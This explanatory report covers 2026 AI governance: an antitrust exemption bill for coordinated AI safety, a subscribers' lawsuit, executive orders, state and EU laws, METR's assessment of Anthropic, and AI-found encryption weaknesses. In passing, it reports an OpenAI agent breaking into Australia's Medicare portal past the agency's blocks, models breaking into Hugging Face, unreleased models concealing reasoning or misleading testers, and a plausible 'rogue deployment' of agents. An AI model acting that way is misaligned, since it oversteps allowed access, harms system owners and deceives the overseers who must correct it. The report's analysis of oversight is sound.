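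The sponsors have said little about this part of the bill. Their announcement, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage and other security threats and does not mention agreed delays.

In the table, the level of risk under present law is an estimate, and a real case would depend on its details.

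| Exchange | Risk under present law | Does the 2015 act protect it? | Would the Banks-Schiff bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker's indicators | Very low | Yes, for attacks on computer systems | Yes, for listed risks |
| A jailbreak | Low | Doubtful | Yes, for listed risks |
| Test results on an unreleased model | Moderate | Generally no | Yes, if they concern a listed risk |
| A shared release standard | Moderate to high | No | Probably, with notice if it limits releases |
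| An agreed slowdown | High | No | Yes, with notice |

The companies would have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and exclusively for security, except that an "insubstantial part" of their action could serve another purpose. Joint action against distillation might fail that test, because it also protects the companies' revenue. The Justice Department could still obtain an injunction if the companies failed to prove their case, or if their cooperation was likely to increase the risks overall.

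The bill does not protect price-fixing, market division or boycotts, but this exclusion applies only to exchanges of information and assistance, not to agreed delays. The list of exclusions also omits two items in the 2015 act, customer lists and plans for future competition. There may be a good reason for this, although a cartel would want the same information. Companies looking for copiers need to compare accounts, and a warning about an unreleased model can reveal a company's plans.

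The bill's fate in Congress is unclear. On 15 September Bloomberg reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that it had become part of the annual defence bill. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in Semafor's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators "had secured" the exemption earlier in the year. Her past tense, and the word "sought" in the headline, suggest that it may since have been removed. U.S. Senate records from July show only that Schiff and Banks filed the text as an amendment to the Senate's defence bill, not that the Senate adopted it. A vote to open debate on that bill failed on 14 July, and debate had still not begun by early November. Congress was still working on defence legislation in early December.

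### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that makes Grok. They brought the case in a federal court in northern California and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the progress of their models, which would leave customers with less for their money.

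Most of the alleged coordination took place on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly welcomed Amodei's proposals within hours of his essay. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs say the coordination began in July, when leading laboratories signed a statement about the competitive pressure that discourages any one laboratory from slowing down alone.

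The plaintiffs take the dangers of AI seriously. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies controlled safety through private agreements. But they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", essentially the reasoning in the engineers' case.

The plaintiffs will find it harder to prove that there was an agreement. Executives who praise an idea in public have not necessarily promised each other anything, and Hassabis said at the time that the details needed work. Since a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, judges can dismiss a complaint early if it describes similar behaviour but nothing that plausibly suggests an agreement. Lehane's confirmation of the three-way talks gives the plaintiffs a little more evidence, but he described talks about safety and did not mention SpaceXAI. If the judge lets the case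 proceed, the plaintiffs could demand internal records that would show what the companies discussed.

On 3 October the case was still at an early stage. No judge had certified a class, so other subscribers had nothing to claim (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

Even a weak lawsuit can make a company's lawyers cautious. Suppose a court found that an unlawful slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, or $240 million in total. Successful antitrust plaintiffs generally receive three times their loss, in this case $720 million, and can collect all of it from any one defendant. No assurance from Woodward or Ferguson could rule out such a claim.

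### European and British law

The EU's treaty and the UK's Competition Act ban anticompetitive agreements in similar terms. Both can permit an agreement that improves products or technology if customers receive a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and enough competition remains. Sharing a jailbreak or technical signs of an attacker's activity would probably raise few problems under either law. Exchanging product plans could be riskier in the EU and UK than in the United States. The EU's highest court held in 2009 that a single meeting between competitors can be enough for a violation.

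A European case also involved something close to an agreed slowdown. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission treated this as a cartel, although the agreement did not involve prices. It did not object to some of the companies' joint work on common technical standards for the same equipment.

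The Commission has given little sign that it wants looser rules for AI. Its competition chief argued in September that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. An American antitrust exemption would not protect the three companies in Europe.

### How much the law holds back

Competition law rarely forbids companies to share information about attackers and jailbreaks. But it slows them down, as the long preparation of the Frontier Model Forum's agreement showed, and smaller developers can less easily spare the time. Miller, a lawyer who advises companies on such questions, thinks frontier developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. The most useful change for such work would be an update of the 2014 statement, followed by a statute that covers jailbreaks as clearly as the 2015 act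 covers hacking.

It is less certain that competition law allows joint measures against model copying. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, was asked in April about the three companies' cooperation and said only that the division was monitoring the field. His answer gave the Forum some reason to be careful, but it could still ask the division for a business review letter on a specific plan, such as a shared list of fraudulent accounts that each member would act on independently.

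Competition law does not stop the companies from telling victims, regulators and the public about their own failures, because none of these are competitors. OpenAI needed no exemption to warn Services Australia about the Medicare breach, and the Forum could publish figures on its exchange without revealing any company's prices or plans. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which supports the Banks-Schiff bill, said companies that can coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent", but his point applies to warnings between rivals.

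An agreed slowdown is the only form of cooperation that clearly needs legislation from Congress. Congress could exempt it from competition law, as Banks and Schiff propose, and let the companies decide when to pause and for how long. It could instead set the limits itself, so the companies would not need an agreement with each other.

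## June to December 2026: government accords, laws and outside evaluators

By early December 2026 Congress had set no such limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google faced presidential orders, signed promises, state and European laws, and outside evaluators they had chosen to let in. Some of this is external oversight, and some is voluntary cooperation set out in documents a president signed.

### Five things oversight can do

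A body with authority over the companies can decide what they must disclose and when. OpenAI made those decisions itself after its agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal. Such a body can also oversee firms that stay outside a voluntary scheme, as SpaceX has stayed outside the Frontier Model Forum. It can inspect firms without their consent, penalise them and publish its findings.

Companies can imitate oversight by voluntarily publishing reports, admitting inspectors and promising to accept the results, but actual oversight makes a difference when a company would rather not do these things.

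An overseer can be useful without having all five powers. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. But it can demand evidence from unwilling people, and its published conclusions put pressure on the aviation regulator to act.

### The June order and the export controls

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, including Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open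 Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

American export controls also cover foreign nationals inside the United States. A company that sells a model online can rarely be sure of every customer's nationality, so complying with a rule that restricts foreigners' access can require it to cut off Americans too.

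The episode showed that the government could stop a frontier model without a new law or the developer's agreement. None of the voluntary schemes gives anyone that power. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). So other developers cannot look up what would lead the government to stop one of their models.

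### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the other executives as Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

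Each company promised four layers of control. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the accord's text. The first layer is internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks or enters systems "in unintended ways". An internal team then checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they reveal.

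This is an improvement on the pledges of 2023 and 2024, which made nobody responsible for checking whether companies kept them. The clause on hacking also directly addresses the summer's break-ins. But the accord is only "morally binding", in Trump's words. It creates no penalty, no supervising agency and no government certification, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out, and it sets no technical standards for what an auditor must test.

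The accord also does not define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes how a developer could hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favourable report. Customers might then take that report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their commercial ties to the developer and an outside check on the quality of their work. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she would profit from such rules, but her example is realistic and nothing in the accord rules it out.

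On 3 December the White House and the six companies agreed on deadlines. By the end of the year, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance by then, according to a White House statement quoted by CNA. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

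Oddly, a company must hire its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to apply, and it writes those standards itself. In that month, a good auditor could help make the standards testable, but the company could also write them to match what it already does.

The accord could have one indirect sanction, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers. A company that publicly promised an independent audit and then held none might have done so. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the commission, is also a vice chair of the White House task force that negotiated the dates. But it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to have "robust" controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that Trump left out the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of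 AI, naming the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA.

### Paris and Dumfries House

Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris call for AI safety and security in November, together with ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. The companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong. BetaKit reports that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Because Google did not sign, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind no longer share the same set of commitments.

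The Dumfries House principles, which King Charles presented on 4 December, are more general. Executives from all three companies attended the launch. One principle is that developers and those who deploy AI "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National. A court or legislature would have to decide what is proportionate.

### California and New York

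California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including all three companies.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company protects its unreleased weights against theft by outsiders and its own staff, which in 2023 was only a pledge. The company must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. It may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

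Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified, because nobody was hurt and the agent got round an Australian agency's blocks rather than OpenAI's.

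SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel. These protections may be as valuable as the incident reports, because staff often know about a problem before it causes an incident. According to Duball, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security months before its models broke into Hugging Face.

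Only California's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, so the bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry the company more than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The 72 hours begin when a company determines that an incident has occurred, so a company that spent a month checking first, as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach, might argue that this period had not yet begun. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The act also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers and publish annual reports.

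### The European Union

The EU's AI Act goes further than either state's law. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models and the computers they run on, and report serious incidents.

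The Commission can demand documents and examine a model through the developer's interface or its source code, or appoint independent experts to examine it. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, at its early 2026 revenue pace, 3% would be just under $1 billion. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, which took in more than $400 billion in 2025, it would be about $12 billion.

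A code of practice sets out how companies can comply with the act. All three signed it and Meta refused, but the act binds developers whether or not they are signatories. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights. If the five-day limit had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 16 August 2026, almost four weeks before it contacted Services Australia.

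The limit probably did not cover the breach, since the agent was running in an internal test and the victim was in Australia. The act mainly concerns models that a company places on the European market, so many of its duties may not apply to a model that stays inside the company. California's summaries of internal risk cover part of this gap. Neither the EU nor the two states require a developer to warn an organisation whose systems its agent has broken into, which is the notice Services Australia needed most.

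The table compares these measures by the five powers. An attorney general can usually demand documents when investigating a suspected violation, but that power does not include a right to inspect at any time.

| Measure | Compel information | Reach unwilling firms | Inspect without consent | Penalise | Report to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June framework | No | No | No | No | No |
| Export controls | Partly, through licensing | Yes | Limited | Yes, and can stop distribution | Little |
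| September accord | No | No | No | No direct penalty | Not required |
| Paris call | No | No | No | None announced | Promised |
| California | Yes, on listed subjects | Yes | No general right | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes, with redactions |
| New York, from 2027 | Yes, on listed subjects | Yes | No general right | Up to $3 million for repeat violations | Yes, with redactions |
| EU | Yes | Yes, if they sell in the EU | Yes | Up to 3% of revenue; can withdraw a model | Partly |

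### Bills before Congress

Besides the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent evaluations, several other bills would give the federal government some of these powers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing an advanced system without taking part. The AI LEAD Act would let people harmed by AI products sue the companies that make them. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that a catastrophe was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson has called consensus "elusive", Duball reports. Bills not passed by 3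 January 2027, when a new Congress begins, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

No American agency has a general right to inspect a frontier developer, so outside evaluators do much of the inspection by invitation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best test of what they can achieve. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, because a company whose models help build their successors could suddenly have abilities nobody has prepared for.

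METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed employees and saw data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones. METR called this access unprecedented. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no fees for its evaluations, but Anthropic and other developers have given it access to models and free usage, which it also uses for its own research.

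Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's combined index of test results, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. METR thought that Anthropic's use of AI probably accounted for much of the speed-up, and found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about the bottlenecks, because its view of them had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

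METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, and it judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

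The private version of the report shows why. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in private was just under 2, and that the company added that a figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty of any such estimate, so "about 2" would have informed readers better. But Anthropic also wrote in private that its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

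METR could not have discovered this difference without access to the private version. Anthropic let it publish the criticism shortly before Anthropic's initial public offering, when bad news could have cost the company money. Five days later, Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The timing suggests that METR's work had some influence, but Anthropic had been preparing its own analysis.

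### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the assessment that was not already public. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could also disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

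Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

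This is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a poor reason to withhold it from a public body that can protect secrets. On 27 November Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, citing the same two reasons as McCandlish. Byrne replied the same day that Anthropic could show the material to his committee in confidence without publishing it, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

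Anthropic could reasonably worry that a committee of politicians would leak the report. It might compromise with Byrne by letting the UK's AI Security Institute, with which it already works, read the report and advise the committee. But the choice is Anthropic's, because although Commons committees can formally order people to hand over papers, in practice they can do little to punish a refusal.

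The terms of METR's work also vary from one job to the next:

| METR's work on Anthropic, 2026 | What METR used | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 before release, September | Ten business days of API access for its capability tests | Could review and edit the summary |
| Misalignment section of the August risk report, October | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
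| Acceleration of research, November | About 11 weeks of internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public facts; removed most of the key evidence |

The September row comes from METR (2026), which did not aim to check whether Anthropic had complied with its own policy. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives the terms of the October review. Anthropic suggested minor wording changes to that review, but METR did not change any of its conclusions in response.

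In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low (METR, 2026). Among other errors, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but mostly because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. METR's independence of mind is hard to fault, but it can examine only what a company shows it, publish only what the company leaves in and return only if the company invites it back.

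METR also cannot require other developers to accept the same treatment. Rival companies can agree to be examined by the same evaluator, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did when METR examined their internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). But the public has no comparable 11-week study of OpenAI or Google, so it cannot tell whether Anthropic is accelerating unusually fast or has only been unusually open about it.

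### The case for leaving it to the companies

Trump has argued that frontier models are very complex and hard for an outsider to get into. The companies know more about their models than any regulator, and detailed rules could be out of date before they took effect. The companies also signed the September accord quickly, 17 days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, whereas the EU took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord in many ways a positive step. Chinese developers are only months behind, so if an American rule delays a release, the United States could lose its lead without the world's models becoming any safer.

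The argument about China is strong against a long mandatory pause but much weaker against the duties now in force in California and the EU. Reporting a break-in within five days takes a few people's time and does not slow the training of the next model. China also regulates its own developers, which generally must pass a government security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, though much of that assessment concerns political content. The six signatories wrote that they considered their controls critical "regardless of whether this is required". If they mean it, a law requiring those controls would add little to their burden and would protect them against a competitor that signs the accord and then saves money by ignoring it.

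### Cooperation as a stopgap

Many company leaders say they want voluntary measures now and laws later. After signing the accord, Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start", and its text leaves open turning the controls into law. Safety frameworks were voluntary until California required them. A year of voluntary audits could likewise prepare for compulsory ones by showing Congress which tests catch real problems, how much access auditors need and what an audit costs.

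But the White House commitments of 2023 were also a stopgap, and more than three years later Congress has still not passed a law to replace them. The September accord could also last, since it has no end date and its signatories wrote only that codifying the steps "may make sense" over time. Under the accord, auditors' findings go to the company's board, with no duty to publish them. If the findings stay there, Congress will learn almost nothing from the experiment. Even without a new law, the companies could share them in confidence with a congressional committee or a federal agency, which would make the stopgap argument much more convincing.

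### Binding powers now

People who want immediate binding oversight point to models that the public has never used. Customers can abandon a bad product, but they have no influence over a model that a company runs only internally. METR's Frontier Risk Report found that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. In November, Axios reported that some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had concealed their reasoning or misled the people testing them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Senator Brian Schatz responded that it was "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year.

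Byrne's committee has made the most complete proposal. Developers promised the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but it found that each company applies its own threshold and judges its own compliance. The UK's AI Security Institute has great expertise but no legal right to examine a model, as Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains. The committee wants a separate regulator with the power to require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training, block releases and suspend services. It also wants companies to report near misses, whereas the Frontier Model Forum prefers to keep such reporting voluntary.

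A regulator with the power to stop training would have to know when to use it. METR had skilled staff, 11 weeks and more access than any outsider before it, and still could not tell whether Anthropic had sped up by a third or tripled its pace. A government body might know less. The American testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. A regulator that made a mistake could stop useful work or, worse, approve a dangerous model and reassure everyone.

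This is a serious objection to some of the powers the committee wants, but not to the right to information. A regulator can demand an incident report or read an unredacted assessment without a theory of when training becomes dangerous, and it would need those documents to develop one. Legislators could therefore grant powers over access and reporting first, and add the power to stop a model as the regulator learned to judge models.

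### When the government is the problem

Some critics worry less about the companies than about the officials who would oversee them. The Commerce Department used an export-control law, the Export Control Reform Act, to stop two of Anthropic's models. The act exempts most decisions of this kind from the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court. An official could use such power to favour one company over another, or to win an unrelated argument. Anthropic has reason to take that possibility seriously after the defence secretary set it a deadline in February over military use of its models. The administration has also kept its framework for testing models largely secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it stopped a model for a good reason.

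The threat of arbitrary bans also harms safety, because a developer that thinks the government will treat a frank report as grounds for one has a motive to test less thoroughly or record less of what it finds.

But this argument supports voluntary cooperation less than its supporters may think. The government was able to act arbitrarily without any AI law because it used a power that Congress had designed for something else. A company cannot avoid that risk by joining an accord, and the accord that Trump signed does not limit what his administration may do to the companies that signed it. A statute could require the government to publish its criteria, decide within a fixed time, give reasons and defend them before a judge. Until Congress passes one, a developer whose model the Commerce Department stops has little choice but to negotiate.

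## December 2026: joint warnings about weaknesses in encryption

While testing unreleased models in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They told the US government, which issued a warning on 2 December without naming the companies. On 5 December, both companies confirmed that the findings were theirs. As of 6 December, neither they nor the government had revealed which encryption methods were affected.

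### The mathematics that encryption relies on

Public-key cryptography lets a browser and a website exchange secrets even if they have never been in contact. The site has two linked keys, one public and one secret. Anyone can use the public key to protect a message or check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can read the message or produce the signature. This is safe as long as nobody can calculate the secret key from the public one.

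RSA, one of the oldest systems of this kind, relies on the difficulty of factoring. A computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but finding the primes from their product is extremely hard, as Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este pe punctul de a face securitatea online inutilă* explains. Anyone with a calculator can find that 3,233 is 61 times 53, but RSA now uses numbers of more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor those on an ordinary computer.

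Elliptic-curve cryptography uses points on a curve and a rule for adding them. A user chooses a secret number, adds a fixed point to itself that many times and publishes the result. Shortcuts make this quick, but recovering the secret number from the result is very hard. According to Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, the best general methods known until October 2026 needed about 2¹²⁸ steps on P-256, a widely used curve.

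A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, though nobody has built one yet. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that mathematicians think are hard even for quantum ones. Two standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) use lattices, grids of points in many dimensions. Roughly, an attacker has to find a grid point very close to a given position, which is extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions, though easy on squared paper. One standard, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a key for their conversation, and the other, ML-DSA, produces signatures.

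Spies have reason to collect encrypted messages they cannot yet read, because they may be able to decrypt them later. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes this strategy, known as "harvest now, decrypt later". This threat is why governments wanted to change encryption well before quantum computers arrived.

### Anthropic's lattice papers

In July 2026, before the December warning, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described attacks on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a common cipher. Neither attack affected products in use. Claude had previously found programming errors in cryptographic software, but these flaws were in the algorithms themselves.

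Knodel (2026) reports in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers new results on lattices in November. Rumours of a disastrous breakthrough soon spread. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of one paper's title on 29 November. By the next morning somebody had recovered the title, presumably by hashing likely titles until one matched.

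Anthropic published four papers that evening. The main one contains a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much longer than anyone uses. At real key sizes it is slower than known attacks, which are themselves impractical. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 independent cryptographers, concluded that the algorithm fell far short of breaking either standard.

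OpenAI and Anthropic say these papers are unrelated to the weaknesses they reported to the government. A US official also described the papers and the reported weaknesses as different discoveries, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The lattice papers are about the replacements for today's encryption, while the secret findings are about encryption already in use. Someone who confused them might delay the switch to post-quantum methods, even though the secret findings are a reason to switch sooner.

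### The statements of 2 and 5 December

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American secrets, told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, such as military command networks, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the agency's instructions, which include making an inventory of the cryptography in use and planning to replace hardware where necessary. The NSA explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems. It wrote that this, together with quantum computing, "presents a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", as quoted by Arab News.

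The same day, the NSA signed a second statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. After consulting the companies, the three agencies concluded that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". But they expected cybercriminals and foreign adversaries to obtain similar AI capabilities, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

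That evening Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly backed the government's guidance and said they were helping others make the change. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, added that the company had received a briefing and that he could not yet share all the details.

*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 3 December, the day the White House and six AI companies agreed on audit deadlines, the Financial Times named OpenAI and Anthropic as the source of the discoveries. The two companies confirmed this two days later in a joint statement on OpenAI's website. They wrote that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

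The companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Finally, they decided to switch their own systems to post-quantum cryptography sooner than planned; the switch had been several years away. Google's target in the table comes from Help Net Security's *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (2026), the European target from Arab News, and the American targets from MeriTalk.

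| Systems | Deadline for the switch |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's own | First half of 2027; critical systems earlier |
| Google's own | 2029 |
| High-risk systems in the EU | End of 2030 |
| US agencies' most important systems | End of 2030 for agreeing keys; end of 2031 for signatures |
| US agencies' remaining systems | 2035 |

The companies' new deadline is probably the best public evidence that the findings are serious. OpenAI and Anthropic know what the weaknesses are, and meeting the date they chose will take a lot of their engineers' time. But they hold model weights that foreign states would like to steal, so they may have more reason to hurry than an ordinary business.

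### Significant, but not immediate and widespread

Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements the NSA signed on 2 December, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The statements are compatible, because a threat can be significant without being both immediate and widespread. The NSA's advisory was for people who guard military and intelligence secrets, some of which must stay secret for decades, while the joint statement was for everyone.

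Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, suggested a more precise answer. Its *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* assumes that well-resourced states might now be able to break at least one widely used encryption system, which would be an "immediate but narrow threat" to those states' most valuable targets.

For example, suppose a government's computers can carry out a billion billion steps of an attack every second.

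| Steps needed to find one secret key | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | About 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | About 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | About two weeks |

If a new method cut the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰, cryptographers might call the system broken, although nobody could carry out the attack. At 2⁸⁰ steps, the government could find about 26 keys a year. It might target another government, or an organisation whose signature millions of websites depend on, but it would not use the attack on an individual's online shopping.

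The published statements would also fit a weakness that nobody can exploit yet. According to Kommersant's *АНБ*, a source told CNN that an AI model had found a theoretical way to break widely used cryptography but had not actually broken it. Outsiders do not have enough information to choose between this account and Mozilla's assumption.

### What cryptographers have worked out

The NSA's advisory asks operators to mark certain algorithms as unapproved, including 256-bit elliptic curves such as P-256, but not RSA. According to Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica*, Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer formerly responsible for the security of the Go programming language, concluded from this that these curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed, and that ordinary computers are enough for the attack. Ryan Hurst objected that the NSA had already dropped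 P-256 in 2015 without anyone confirming an attack. Xataka points out that this does not explain why EdDSA, another 256-bit system, is now on the list.

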